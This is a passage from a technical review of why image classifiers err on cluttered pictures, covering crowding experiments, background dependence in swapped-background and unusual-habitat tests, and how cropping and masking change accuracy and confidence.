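The last row shows that when the networks made mistakes, they named the flanker only about 0.01 percentage points more often than any other wrong letter. This matters for the dispute about interference, because if the flanker lowered accuracy by competing with the target, the networks should have named it often. The flanker seems to have weakened the evidence for the target without becoming a rival answer. The training may partly explain this, since the networks had never seen a letter in the flanker's position and perhaps could not recognise one there.

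Doerig, Bornet and colleagues, in *Crowding reveals fundamental differences in local vs. global processing*, used a task in which the flanker can't be an answer. The target was two short vertical lines, one above the other and slightly out of line, and the question was whether the offset was to the left or right. They showed the pictures to AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, and to two versions of ResNet-50. They kept the classifiers' weights fixed and trained a small additional network at each layer to read the offset's direction from the features, to measure how much information about the target remained.

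Drawing a square around the lines made the offset harder for the classifiers to read, as it does for people. But people recover almost completely when more squares appear on either side of the first, an effect the researchers call uncrowding. They fail again if stars replace some of the squares. The classifiers never recovered, and extra shapes either hurt their performance further or had no effect. Training ResNet-50 to rely on shape instead of texture didn't help, which led the researchers to attribute the failure to the design of these networks rather than their training.

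People apparently recover because they see the row of squares as one thing and the lines as another. The picture therefore contains enough information to solve the task, so ambiguity in the picture cannot explain a network's failure. Information about the offset can also remain in a network's features when it is harder to read out. With diamonds around the lines, the answers read from ResNet-50 were below chance, so its features still carried this information but led to the wrong answer.

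The same laboratory later built networks that do recover. *Capsule networks as recurrent models of grouping and segmentation* (Doerig, Schmittwilken and colleagues, 2020) describes networks whose features are grouped into capsules. Each low-level capsule predicts what the capsules above it should contain, and over several rounds the network strengthens the predictions that agree. A row of squares produces many agreeing predictions, so one capsule represents the row and another represents the lines. When there is only one square, the square and the lines often end up in the same capsule, which degrades the representation of both.

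These networks showed both crowding and uncrowding, though no training picture contained both lines and shapes. When the researchers replaced the capsules with ordinary layers, uncrowding disappeared, even if the new layers also processed the picture in several rounds. Accuracy did not drop when the lines were beside the shapes instead of inside them, so the mere presence of a second object did no harm in these networks. *Beyond Bouma's window* (Doerig, Bornet and colleagues, 2019) also found that grouping matters. It compared 12 models of human crowding, and those with a grouping step explained the data best.

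Capsules needed too much computation to train on ImageNet, so they were not a practical remedy for image classifiers. People also seem to need time for grouping. In an experiment with the offset lines between two drawn boxes, people performed poorly when they saw the picture for about a tenth of a second or less, and better when they saw it for longer.

### Clutter that hides nothing

Crowding experiments usually test networks on arrangements that were missing from their training. Michaelis, Bethge and Ecker (2018), in *One-Shot Segmentation in Clutter*, avoided this problem by training on scenes of 4 to 256 handwritten characters from Omniglot, a collection of many alphabets. The network had to find a given character in each scene. Each character had its own random colour, and they drew the target last so that nothing covered it.

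More characters could make the search harder for two reasons. The surrounding strokes may disrupt recognition, or the network may have more chances to pick the wrong character. Michaelis and colleagues separated these explanations by giving two networks the location of every character. Both networks compared a small crop around each character with the target. One received the whole crop, and the other received only the character from it. A third network, MaskNet, had to find and outline the characters, then blanked out the rest before comparing them with the target.

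| Characters in the scene | Neighbours removed | Neighbours visible | MaskNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.6% | 97.0% | 97.4% |
| 16 | 98.9% | 82.2% | 87.0% |
| 64 | 97.8% | 54.7% | 66.1% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 41.3% | 57.7% |

The figures are the percentages of scenes in which the network located the target correctly. With the neighbours removed, choosing among 256 characters was only slightly harder than choosing among four. With the neighbours visible, accuracy fell by more than half, though both networks made the same number of comparisons. Some of the difference comes from the test, because removing the neighbours leaves most of the wrong characters as fragments that are easy to reject. MaskNet did better than the network with the neighbours visible, even though it was not given the characters' locations.

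This is probably the clearest evidence that networks themselves can fail in clutter. The target was always in full view, colour alone distinguished it from its neighbours, and each network had trained on millions of scenes like those it was tested on. But these were small networks with six convolutional layers, and the densest scenes packed 256 characters into 96 by 96 pixels, which is far more cluttered than a photograph of a dog beside a guitar.

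### Object count and noise

A newer study, *Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2026), offers evidence from ordinary photographs. It tested six open-vocabulary detectors, which search a picture for whatever objects a text names, and measured robustness as accuracy on degraded pictures divided by accuracy on clean ones. One version of a detector called GLIP scored 46.6 on clean COCO pictures and 26.2 on pixelated ones, for a robustness of 0.56.

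Nearly all the detectors were highly robust when a picture had only one object. Robustness began to fall above three objects and levelled off at around ten. This pattern would be expected if objects interfere with each other, because the detector would then have less spare evidence for each one when the picture gets worse.

Object size could produce the same pattern. Pixelation removes proportionally more detail from small objects, and objects tend to be smaller in pictures with ten of them than in pictures with one. The researchers found that large objects were more robust. They also found robustness nearly twice as high on ODinW-13, a group of 13 detection datasets, as on COCO. ODinW-13 has more single-object pictures (about half, compared with 12% in COCO), but it also has a smaller share of very small objects (about 10%, compared with 42%). Nobody varied the number of objects while holding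 their size constant.

The amount of overlap between objects made almost no difference to robustness, which surprised the researchers. This result counts against interference, because features should mix most when objects are closest together, as they are when they overlap.

### Several objects on a black background

If classifiers badly mixed up neighbouring objects, they should be unable to list what is in a collage. Anzaku and colleagues built the PatchML collages partly to test whether classifiers trained on single labels recognise several unrelated objects or rely on which objects usually appear together. They chose objects at random from ImageNet's validation images, cut them out in rectangular patches, and placed two, three, four, six or nine patches on a black 512-by-512-pixel square. Each patch had its own grid cell, so none overlapped.

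The 315 classifiers could still rank several of the correct classes highly on random collages, though their typical scores were lower than on natural photographs. Anzaku and colleagues suggest that the scores were lower partly because the collages break up the usual relationships between objects. The exact scores are uncertain because the published formula can't have produced them. The printed examples are easier to interpret, though the researchers chose them and they come from the best of the 315 networks. In several collages of nine objects, that network's nine top-ranked classes were exactly the nine correct ones. In others it missed one, such as a zucchini or a gas pump.

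The probabilities were low even where the ranking was good. In one collage of nine patches, "hammerhead", "monarch" and three other classes near the top had between 2.3% and 3.8% each. Competition can explain some of this, because nine equal shares would be 11% each. Dilution probably explains more, since each patch fills at most a sixteenth of the square.

So a classifier can recognise most of the objects in a crowded picture and still assign very little confidence to any one of them. The scoring view would predict this result, which is hard to reconcile with severe mixing. Moderate mixing is still possible, because a class can stay in the top nine out of 1,000 after losing much of its logit, and only the logit test would detect that loss. The patches also sat side by side in separate cells, which may have limited mixing, since in the capsule networks, at least, flankers did no harm unless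 they surrounded the target.

### Pasted edges and unfamiliar combinations

Most of these experiments used artificial pictures, which may be why the networks failed. Cutting and pasting leaves abrupt edges that no camera would produce, and it can combine objects that never appeared together in the training photographs. A detector that has learned which objects belong in a living room may also misjudge an elephant there because it doesn't fit the scene. Rosenfeld and colleagues raise all these possibilities themselves.

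They tested the second explanation, unfamiliar pairs of classes, by copying an object to another place in the same photograph, so that every combination of classes had occurred naturally. The detector still made mistakes in four randomly chosen pictures. For example, it labelled a cow's foot as a remote control when the foot was near a television. Unfamiliar pairs are therefore not the whole explanation. But the copies had the same cut edges as before and often ended up in places where such an object would not normally be.

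Unfamiliarity seems to matter more than mixing in the digit experiments. Volokitin and colleagues also trained networks on digits with a flanker 120 pixels away on each side. These networks recognised flanked digits better than single ones at that spacing, but worse than single ones when the flankers were 240 pixels away. Mixing should weaken with distance, so the wider spacing should have been easier. Apparently, what the networks had learned from the 120-pixel arrangement did not carry over to the wider one.

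That result also weakens the other crowding experiments as evidence of interference, since Lonnqvist and colleagues trained their networks without flankers. It doesn't affect the Omniglot scenes, because those networks saw only pasted characters and were trained and tested on the same kind of clutter. PatchML's collages contain pasted edges and odd combinations of objects, but the best networks could still list most of the objects, which suggests that these features don't harm classifiers much.

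Karjauv's masking test used ordinary ImageNet pictures, without pasted objects. Covering the background hardly changed how often the recorded class ranked first on the object itself, and an effect as large as the one in the Omniglot scenes would have been easy to see. Interference is therefore probably a minor cause of low confidence in the average photograph, and a more serious one where objects are small, tightly packed or inside one another.

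## The view that networks judge by the scene around the object

A network can misclassify an object because its surroundings usually accompany another class. *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2024) gives the example of a cheetah after a snowfall in South Africa. Photographs of snow leopards contain far more snow than photographs of cheetahs, so the snow is evidence for a snow leopard.

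Snow can add evidence for "snow leopard" at its own positions in the grid without interfering with the cheetah's features. Karjauv's masking result for the object's own positions therefore doesn't rule out this kind of effect.

### How training rewards the background

In a network with average pooling, each training photograph changes the weight between feature $k$ and the recorded class $c$ by an amount proportional to

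$$(1-p_c)\,h_k$$

where $p_c$ is the probability the network gave the class and $h_k$ is the feature's average over the grid. The expression doesn't depend on where in the picture the feature was active. In a photograph labelled "snow leopard", a feature that responds to snow gains weight just as one that responds to spots does. It loses weight again on snowy pictures with other labels, so background cues keep large weights only if they help to predict the label.

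Suppose snow appears in 90% of snow leopard photographs and 10% of cheetah photographs, and the two classes are equally common. Snow then multiplies the odds of "snow leopard" over "cheetah" by nine, which adds ln 9, or 2.2, to the difference between their logits. Its absence favors "cheetah" by the same amount. If a cheetah's own appearance gives its class a logit lead of 1.5, and no other classes matter, the network's probability for "cheetah" is 0.82 without any background cue. It rises to 0.98 on bare ground and falls to 0.33 in snow.

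Using the cue still lowers the average training penalty across all such cheetah photographs, from 0.20 to 0.13, because nine in ten have no snow. The penalty rises only for the rare cheetahs in snow.

### Swapped backgrounds in 2020

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured the effect by moving objects between photographs. They grouped some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones, including dog, bird, insect and fish, and prepared 450 test pictures for each. The GrabCut algorithm separated each object from its surroundings, and the researchers removed bad cutouts from the test set by hand.

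To make pictures of the background alone, they replaced the box around the object with repeated copies of a strip from elsewhere in the picture. They avoided software that generates a plausible filling, because it might learn to fill a hole in a picture of a flower with an insect. They then pasted the cut-out objects onto these backgrounds.

Pasted edges and traces of the old scene can cause mistakes whatever the new background shows. The researchers therefore made two sets of images, one with backgrounds from other pictures of the same class and one with backgrounds from randomly chosen classes. The difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of a misleading background. The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other only on photographs from the nine broad classes.

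| Test pictures | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background alone | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The gap was 6.0 points for the first network and 14.3 for the second. Across all the designs the researchers tested, it was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and about 13 to 22 after training on the nine classes. They could not fully explain why ImageNet training helped. Training on narrower classes reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more photographs of the same classes made no noticeable difference.

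Pasting reduced the ImageNet network's accuracy more than the misleading background did. Accuracy fell by 13.9 points when the object was pasted onto another background from its own class, more than twice the 6.0 points lost by changing the background's class. This weakens the researchers' estimate that classifiers need the background to get about 35% of the pictures right. They counted pictures that a network classified correctly at first but got wrong once the object was pasted onto a random background, so the 35% includes errors caused by pasting.

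Networks trained only on backgrounds reached 40–50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. Backgrounds evidently contain a good deal of information about the class, but some of it may come from the size of the box replaced to remove the object. A network trained only on objects against plain black still scored about 23% on backgrounds alone.

The most misleading backgrounds had a much larger effect. For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers found at least one background that made the classifier predict the background's class instead of the object's. A single insect background could make a ResNet-50 classify up to 52% of the non-insect objects as insects. That network was trained on the nine classes, and networks trained that way depended more on backgrounds. Searching for the worst case also gives little indication of how often a photographer would find such a combination. In the original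 photographs, few backgrounds caused mistakes.

Xiao and colleagues reduced networks' dependence on the background by training them on objects with random backgrounds. This raised accuracy on the random-background test by 17.3 points but lowered it on the original photographs. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet were better at guessing the class from the background alone, but also better at recognising objects on the wrong background.

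### Newer tests with unusual backgrounds

Studies have found that classifiers' accuracy on some classes depends heavily on the background. In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), adding random noise to a background region in photographs of loggerhead turtles reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 96.9% to 23.1%, and that of one version of CLIP from 84.6% to 30.8%. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), CLIP recognised waterbirds 88.3% of the time against a water background and 70.1% against land.

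Larger networks do better on the random-background pictures from 2020. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) reports 91.9% for a large version of CLIP, compared with 78% for the best networks in the original study. Cutting out the object raised the score to only 95.2%, even with the true label used to choose the best cutout, so the background could have lowered CLIP's score only slightly. Without a score for backgrounds from the object's own class, though, we can't separate CLIP's dependence on the background from its tolerance of pasted edges.

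A more demanding test from 2026 still finds an effect. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the holes with generated scenery, and inserted objects from other classes. They also measured how different the new object's class was from the class of the object it replaced. Their measure compares the weights that a classifier has learned for the two classes. If $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the lists of weights for classes $a$ and $b$, the distance is

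$$d(a,b) = 1-\frac{w_a\cdot w_b}{\|w_a\|\,\|w_b\|}$$

This distance is zero when the two lists are proportional and grows as they become less alike. The researchers put the distances from ten networks on a common scale and averaged them.

Accuracy fell in all 35 networks as the distance between the paired classes grew, by about 9 to 19 percentage points from the closest pairs to the most distant. Controlling for the object's size and position and for visible edges did not eliminate the decline. On backgrounds alone, six networks named the missing object's exact class 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes closest to the missing object's class.

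The result depends on how the researchers measured distance. The curves looked different when they used WordNet or CLIP's text features instead, so the decline relates to what classifiers treat as similar rather than how odd a combination would look to a person. Some backgrounds even made recognition easier as the distance grew, and these more often showed human surroundings than nature. The six networks the researchers describe in most detail date from 2021 or earlier.

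Bersch and colleagues examined the patches of one transformer, ViT-B/16, on 75,000 of these pictures. As the distance grew, most of the extra errors came from pictures in which few patches supported the object's class. In other errors, many patches supported the right class, which was among the network's top five answers in 98.7% of those cases and typically in second place.

The researchers then wrote a rule that swaps the top two classes if their logits are close and the patches for the second class form a tighter cluster. The rule corrected 4,277 of these errors and changed 456 correct answers to wrong ones. They chose the rule using the same pictures they tested it on, so it would probably do less well on new ones. The result still suggests that part of the problem arises when the network combines evidence from the object with evidence from the scene, as in the earlier example of competition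 between a guitar and a dog.

Models that answer questions about pictures have a similar weakness. Li, Ling and colleagues (*ORIC*, 2025) tested 18 of them on photographs with objects in unexpected places, and on questions about objects that the scene would suggest but that were absent. The models did significantly worse in both cases.

### Animals photographed in unusual places

Natural photographs avoid the problem of pasted edges. CounterAnimal, a test set from 2024, contains photographs of 45 ImageNet animal classes, taken from the nature app iNaturalist. According to *SwordBench* (2026), one part of the set shows the animals in their typical habitat and the other shows them against uncommon backgrounds, such as polar bears on grass.

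Rubinstein and colleagues found that CLIP's accuracy was 15.0 points lower on the uncommon backgrounds. To see how much of this gap the backgrounds caused, they used another network to outline every object, then greyed out the rest of the picture and enlarged the cutout. They classified the cutout that a group of CLIP networks was least uncertain about. The gap shrank to 8.8 points, or 8.5 when they used the true label to pick the cutout. More than half of the gap remained with almost no background visible, which suggests that the animals in the uncommon set are also harder to recognise for other reasons.

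The gap is smaller in SigLIP 2, a newer network of the same type. Janouskova and colleagues report that it recognised 95.5% of the animals on common backgrounds and 89.4% on uncommon ones. Cropping each picture to the animal barely changed the gap, with scores of 94.2% and 88.4%. They warn that the detector they used for cropping had trouble with some animals, such as thin spiders.

Wrong labels make gaps of this size harder to interpret. Volkov and colleagues checked CounterAnimal in the same way as ImageNetV2, using the 10,444 of its 13,334 pictures on which their two models agreed. They estimate that at least 4.8% of these pictures have wrong labels. Subtracting ImageNet's 1.95% error rate leaves at least 293 wrong labels, or 2.8% of those checked. Errors spread evenly would lower both scores and hardly affect the gap, but if most are in the uncommon set, they could account for a good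 part of SigLIP 2's 6-point gap, though not of CLIP's 15-point gap.

Wildlife researchers face the same problem with camera traps, which photograph passing animals from a fixed position. If a classifier's training pictures come from only a few cameras, they repeat the same few backgrounds. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) used pictures from twenty camera traps and found that classifiers did poorly on pictures from locations missing from their training data.

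Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, report that accuracy sometimes collapses in a new region, partly because the backgrounds change and partly because the region has species the classifier has never seen. They recommend finding the animal first with a general detector, then training a classifier on a small set of labelled pictures from the region. Removing the background alone would not help with an unfamiliar species.

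### Context as legitimate evidence

The usual reply is that surroundings are real evidence and a good classifier should use them. In the snow leopard example, a network that ignored the snow would have a higher average penalty and make worse predictions on new photographs from the same source as the training set. Relying on snow becomes a fault only if the link between snow and the label changes, for example when someone uses the classifier where cheetahs appear in snow.

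Some objects can be identified only from the scene around them. Volkov and colleagues show a minivan in a photograph of a balloon and someone's sock in a photograph of a fountain, both so small that they are unrecognisable when enlarged and viewed without their surroundings. Xiao and colleagues accept that the background may be necessary when an object is blurred or distorted, and that people use it too.

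Context also helps with objects that are large and sharp but resemble other classes. Janouskova and colleagues tested this with FungiTastic, a collection of mushroom photographs with notes on where each mushroom grew. A network shown only the mushroom had an accuracy of 44.0%. Adjusting its probabilities for how often each species grows in the recorded habitat raised accuracy to 48.2%. Because the habitat came from written notes, the photographs' backgrounds can't explain the improvement.

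In *Learning to See the Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Sarker and colleagues (2022) compared how well people and networks infer an object from its surroundings. They replaced household objects in a simulated home with invented ones, following fixed rules about which object went where. Participants watched 40 short clips of these scenes, then had to identify the invented object in 40 clips where a black box hid it.

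The 160 online participants did better than chance but made many mistakes. Those who had learned the objects' names during training did only slightly better than those who had not. A network called SeCo, which processes an object and its surroundings separately and stores the associations between them, outperformed both groups. However, SeCo had a large advantage because it had already learned from big collections of photographs, while the participants had seen each training clip once.

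The experiment shows that people can learn to use context, but they took 13 seconds or more per answer on average and could not see the object. It therefore provides little evidence about how strongly a background affects someone who sees a cheetah in plain view. *Object Recognition with and without Objects* (2016), an older comparison on 127 ImageNet classes, suggests that people depend on the scene less than networks do. People were better than networks at naming an object shown without its background, and networks were much better at guessing it from the background alone.

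### Classifying the object and the whole picture separately

If context sometimes helps and sometimes misleads, a system can classify the object and the whole picture separately and then combine the answers. Janouskova and colleagues illustrate this by giving CLIP two pictures and a short list of possible names. CLIP labelled the whole first picture "tennis ball" with 89% confidence, but correctly labelled a tight crop of it "apple" with 99%. It correctly labelled the whole second picture "car" with 80% confidence, but labelled the crop "plug" with 46%. Choosing the more confident label gives the right name both times.

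In their method, a detector first finds the object. One network then classifies the crop, another classifies the whole picture, and a simple rule combines the results. The rule may take the more confident answer, or add the two sets of logits with learned weights. Or it may use the crop's answer unless its confidence is below a threshold, and use the whole picture only then.

On ImageNet, the network for whole pictures was right 82.4% of the time, the one for crops 85.6%, and the combination 87.0%. But the researchers used the recorded label to tell the detector which class to look for. In a picture of a guitar and a dog, this would point the classifier to whichever object the label names. On the pictures whose labels earlier relabelling studies agreed on, both networks scored 92.0% and the combination scored 93.8%. This is better evidence that the object and its surroundings are useful together.

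Combining any two networks tends to raise accuracy, so the researchers also tested two networks of the same kind together. On the mushroom photographs, a crop network and a whole-picture network together scored 48.3% and two whole-picture networks scored 48.5%, so separating the object from its surroundings had no extra benefit. It did help on a set of ImageNet objects with unusual backgrounds, where the mixed pair scored 88.8%, compared with 82.9% for two whole-picture networks and 86.6% for two crop networks.

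The best way to combine the answers depends on whether the object and the scene will disagree, and ordinary training data may not show this. In Spawrious, a set of artificial dog pictures, each breed has one kind of background in training and another in the test. The whole-picture network was right on 99.9% of held-out pictures with the training backgrounds, but on only 43.2% of the test pictures. The crop network was right on 91.3% of the test pictures.

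Using the prediction from the crop unless its confidence was low kept the combined score at 91.3%, while using whichever prediction was more confident, from the crop or the whole picture, gave 76.7%. When the researchers chose the rule that worked best on the held-out pictures, the score was 43.0%. The breed always matched the background in those pictures, so testing on them gave no reason to trust the crop over the whole picture.

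## What cropping and masking do to accuracy and confidence

If distractors cause a classifier's mistakes and low confidence, removing them should correct its answers and raise its confidence. Researchers have tested this with crops, which enlarge whatever remains, and with masks, which leave the object at its original size. Because enlarging the object also undoes dilution, an improvement after cropping doesn't prove that the distractors caused the problem.

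Most of these experiments measure accuracy and report little about confidence. Many also use the recorded label to decide which part of the picture to keep, but a classifier in everyday use has no such label.

### The best of 324 crops

The most extensive test is in *ImageNet-Hard*, where Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues gave six classifiers 324 versions of every picture. They resized each picture to 36 sizes, with the shorter side between 10 and 1,024 pixels long. At each size, they divided the picture into a three-by-three grid and cropped a 224-by-224-pixel square centred on each cell, filling any area beyond the picture's edge with black. At the largest size, a crop spans about a fifth of the picture's shorter side. At the smallest, the whole picture takes up a tiny part of the crop and the rest is black.

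The researchers counted a picture as correct if the classifier labeled at least one version of it correctly. The table gives results for four of the classifiers, scored against ImageNet's original labels.

| Classifier | Usual crop | Best of 36 crops | Best of 324 crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.16% | 85.19% | 90.03% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.75% | 94.46% | 96.78% |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.75% | 95.05% | 97.19% |
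| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.03% | 94.19% | 96.78% |
| Random guessing | 0.1% | 3.6% | 32.4% |

In this table, "best" means that the crop was chosen using the recorded label, so a picture counts as correct if the classifier gives that label on any version. Suppose a picture shows a guitar and a dog, and the classifier answers "dog" on 323 versions and "guitar" on one. The picture counts as correct whether its label is "guitar" or "dog". The scores therefore show that a suitable crop usually exists, but not that a classifier could find it without the label.

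The researchers also used the labels to choose the set of 36 crops. They started with the combination of size and position that gave the most correct answers, then repeatedly added the one that corrected the most remaining pictures, until they had 36. The set therefore mixes sizes and positions, although 36 is also the number of sizes they tried.

The figures for random guessing come from dividing the number of attempts by the 1,000 classes. They are too low to be a fair comparison, because a classifier's mistakes are not random. If it has narrowed a dog down to five breeds and different crops change which one it picks, the right breed will probably come up within a few dozen attempts. That can happen even if the picture contains no distractor.

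Repeated attempts seem to explain a good part of the gain. ResNet-50 was right on at least one shrunken version of 85.84% of the pictures, ten percentage points more than with the usual crop. Most shrunken versions show the whole picture, with every distractor still present and the object smaller. Some may help by restoring parts that the usual crop cuts off. Enlarged versions did better, at 96.30%, and for 7.59% of the pictures only enlarged versions worked. But 26 of the 36 sizes were enlargements and only nine were reductions, so the classifier also had far more attempts with enlarged versions.

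Taesiri and colleagues found that AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, was about as accurate with the best crop of each image as a leading 2022 classifier was with one crop. They suggest that progress in those ten years may have come largely from learning where to look, rather than from better features. The comparison favors AlexNet too much to establish this, because its best crop was chosen from 324 using the correct label.

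The ImageNet-A result is better evidence for cropping because the crops were chosen without using the pictures' labels. Enlarging every picture and keeping the centre raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. ImageNet-A consists of pictures that classifiers had got wrong, so almost any change to them might produce a few correct answers. However, taking the most confident answer from shrunken versions gave only 2.79%, so enlargement itself helped. The pictures tend to have more objects than ImageNet's, with the labelled one near the middle. Enlarging and cropping in the same way lowered CLIP's accuracy, perhaps because CLIP needs some background around an object.

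The team also collected pictures from ImageNet and related test sets that CLIP got wrong in all 324 cropped versions, and named the collection ImageNet-Hard. People checked 3,133 doubtful labels and rejected 2,280 of the pictures. The final set has 10,980 pictures, and the researchers estimate that 14.7% of the labels are still wrong. ResNet-50 was right on 14.74% of the set with its usual crop. EfficientNet-L2, the best classifier they tested, reached 39.00%.

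A language model classified 60.6% of EfficientNet-L2's wrong answers as unrelated to the label, such as "plectrum" for a llama. The team attributes many of these errors to abstract images and to objects in unusual poses or forms, which a better crop would not change.

### Boxes around the labelled object

A person can also mark the object in a photograph. ObjectNet, a test set that Barbu and colleagues published in 2019, has 50,000 photographs of household objects. Paid workers took them with their phones, varying the backgrounds and angles. Standard classifiers were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on these photographs than on ImageNet.

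Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that ObjectNet's photographs often contain several objects, whereas the classifiers had learned from less cluttered pictures. He drew a box around the labelled object in each of the 18,574 photographs from the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. He then ran six classifiers on the boxed areas and on the full photographs.

Borji's classifiers were 20 to 30 percentage points more accurate on the boxes than on full photographs. For bananas, accuracy rose from 26.88% to 70.3%. The gain was only 10 to 15 points over the accuracy that Barbu and colleagues had published, because their classifiers did better than Borji's on full photographs. He suspects that they had combined the predictions for several altered copies of each photograph. The larger gain better measures the effect of the boxes because it comes from running the same code on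 both inputs.

Borji's boxes depend on the label, as the best of 324 crops does, because each box singles out the object the classifier should name. A box also removes distractors, enlarges the object and centres it, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

Even so, Borji estimates in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification* (2021) that adding 30 points to the published results would leave accuracy at least 15 points below ImageNet's. Some of that gap has causes other than clutter. Borji found objects that people could hardly recognise, such as a shovel partly hidden by the hand holding it, and Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of the 18,574 labels are wrong.

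### Crops from the relabelled ImageNet

Results on the largest recent set of crops seem to contradict Borji's. Volkov and colleagues cut out every object they had marked in ImageNet's validation pictures, producing 96,051 tight crops that each cover a third of the picture on average. EVA-02 was right on 91.43% of the whole pictures but only 57.95% of the tight crops.

They also made wider crops by expanding each box in all four directions until it met another box. They left out boxes that already overlapped. The remaining 38,628 crops cover 82% of the picture on average, and each contains exactly one annotated object. EVA-02's accuracy on them was 77.81%.

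These figures are not good evidence that removing distractors does harm, because the researchers scored the whole pictures permissively but required an answer for a crop to match the object in that crop. The tight crops also include minor objects, such as the sock in the photograph of a fountain, and a picture with six boxes counts six times.

Other figures from the same study allow a fairer comparison. EVA-02 correctly named the largest object 80.64% of the time from a tight crop of it and about 80.2% of the time from the whole picture. The whole-picture figure is an average weighted by the number of pictures of each type. EVA-02's answer matched the largest object in 58.80% of the 16,666 multi-label pictures. It was right on 91.52% of the 31,448 single-label pictures, where every valid answer names the same class.

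So cropping made almost no difference to how often EVA-02 named the largest object, even though the published comparison lists a drop of 10.8 points. The same calculation for EfficientNetV2 gives a small gain, from 77.6% to 79.57%. Both results are approximate because a large object can have several labels, and the two tests may have treated those labels differently.

An average change near zero may hide larger changes in both directions. On a multi-label picture, the crop singles out the object to name, which should help the classifier. But it also removes surroundings that may have been useful, and it produces a tighter view than most of the pictures the network was trained on.

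Accuracy is also lower on the wider crops partly because of which objects they contain. When an object is alone in its picture, its box expands to fill the frame, so no cropping is needed. The errors probably come mostly from objects cut out of busier pictures, which tend to be smaller and less prominent. EVA-02 also has trouble naming small objects from the whole picture. Its answer matched the second-largest object in a multi-label picture 32.72% of the time and the fifth-largest only 10.03%.

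The researchers also counted how often EVA-02 was right on at least one of a picture's tight crops. This was 92.16% of the time, less than a point above its accuracy on whole pictures, whereas the best of 324 crops had raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 21 points. EVA-02 had less room to improve, but it also had only about two crops per picture on average, and each answer had to match the object in its own crop. The difference is another reason to think that ResNet-50's larger gain came partly from having more attempts.

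### Covering the background

Masking removes distractors but does not undo dilution. Taesiri and colleagues covered everything outside the box around the labelled object in ImageNet images, and accuracy fell for all six classifiers they tested. ResNet-50 fell from 75.75% to 68.02%, ViT-B/32 from 75.75% to 67.46%, and CLIP from 75.03% to 74.46%. If distractors caused most mistakes, accuracy should have risen, especially since the box also shows which object the label refers to.

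The loss of useful surroundings may explain part of this. ResNet-50 still gave the recorded label for 6.18% of the pictures when the object was covered and only the background was visible. The mask itself may also have caused mistakes, because a network computes features from a black patch as it does from any other part of a picture, and most of its training photographs contain no such patches.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) study the errors that masking causes in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. When they blacked out parts of a photograph of a flatworm (an example also used in the 2023 textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*), ResNet-50 classified it as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling". The classification was wrong whether they removed the most important regions, the least important ones or a random selection. Scattered black squares look somewhat like a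 crossword, so the mask added evidence for a new class while removing evidence for the worm.

This complicates the logit test, because a mask over the dog may leave the guitar's logit unchanged but still lower confidence in "guitar" by raising the logit of a class that resembles the mask. The shape of the mask probably matters too. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, removing pixels at random can change a classifier's answers more than removing them in an orderly way, because the random pattern adds information. A solid cover around a single box may therefore disrupt the classifier less than the patches on the flatworm.

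Jain and colleagues recommend transformers for such tests because researchers can leave out some of a transformer's patches instead of painting them black, whereas a convolutional network needs a value for every pixel. On the flatworm pictures, a small transformer either kept its original answer or gave a reasonable one for the parts that remained. But using a transformer is not enough. The transformer ViT-B/32 lost eight points when Taesiri and colleagues covered the background instead of leaving patches out.

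Another way to deal with the unfamiliar input is to train on it. Borji prepared three versions of 1,000 photographs from ten COCO classes: the full picture, a crop of the box around one object, and the object cut out along its outline on a dark background. He trained a separate ResNet-18 on each version, using 700 of the photographs, and tested it on the same version of the other 300. Accuracy was 66.9% for full pictures, 78% for crops and 80.3% for cut-out objects.

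The difference between full pictures and boxes amounts to about 33 test photographs. The difference between boxes and outlines is only seven, which could easily be chance. The first difference is more convincing, and it suggests that removing the surroundings can help once a network has been trained on pictures without them. But the objects filled only about 19% of the full pictures, so cropping to the boxes also made the objects fill much more of the image. The boxes also indicated which object to name, both in training and in the test.

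### Regions chosen to keep confidence high

An algorithm can also choose the region itself, by searching for the part of the picture that matters most to a classifier. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017), Fong and Vedaldi set out to explain classifiers by learning how their output depends on changes to the input. One common way to do this is to give each pixel $i$ a value $m_i$ between 0 (covered) and 1 (visible), and to look for the mask that minimises

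$$\lambda \sum_i m_i - \ln p_c(x_m)$$

Here $x_m$ is the masked picture, $p_c$ is the probability of a chosen class $c$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for leaving pixels visible. The first term shrinks the visible region, and the second penalises masks that lower the confidence in the class. The search adjusts the mask in small steps and does not change the network's weights.

Finding the region of a picture that is important to a classifier usually takes hundreds of steps per picture, according to Dabkowski and Gal (2017) in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*. They trained a second network to predict this region in a single pass, which is fast enough for video. They suggest using such methods to find out, for example, whether a classifier recognises a polar bear by the bear or by the snow.

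Someone has to choose a class before running the search. For the picture of the guitar and the dog, a search for "guitar" would tend to keep the guitar and cover the dog, while a search for "dog" would do the reverse. Both could end with high confidence. Because the search selects for high confidence, reaching it does not confirm that the chosen class is correct.

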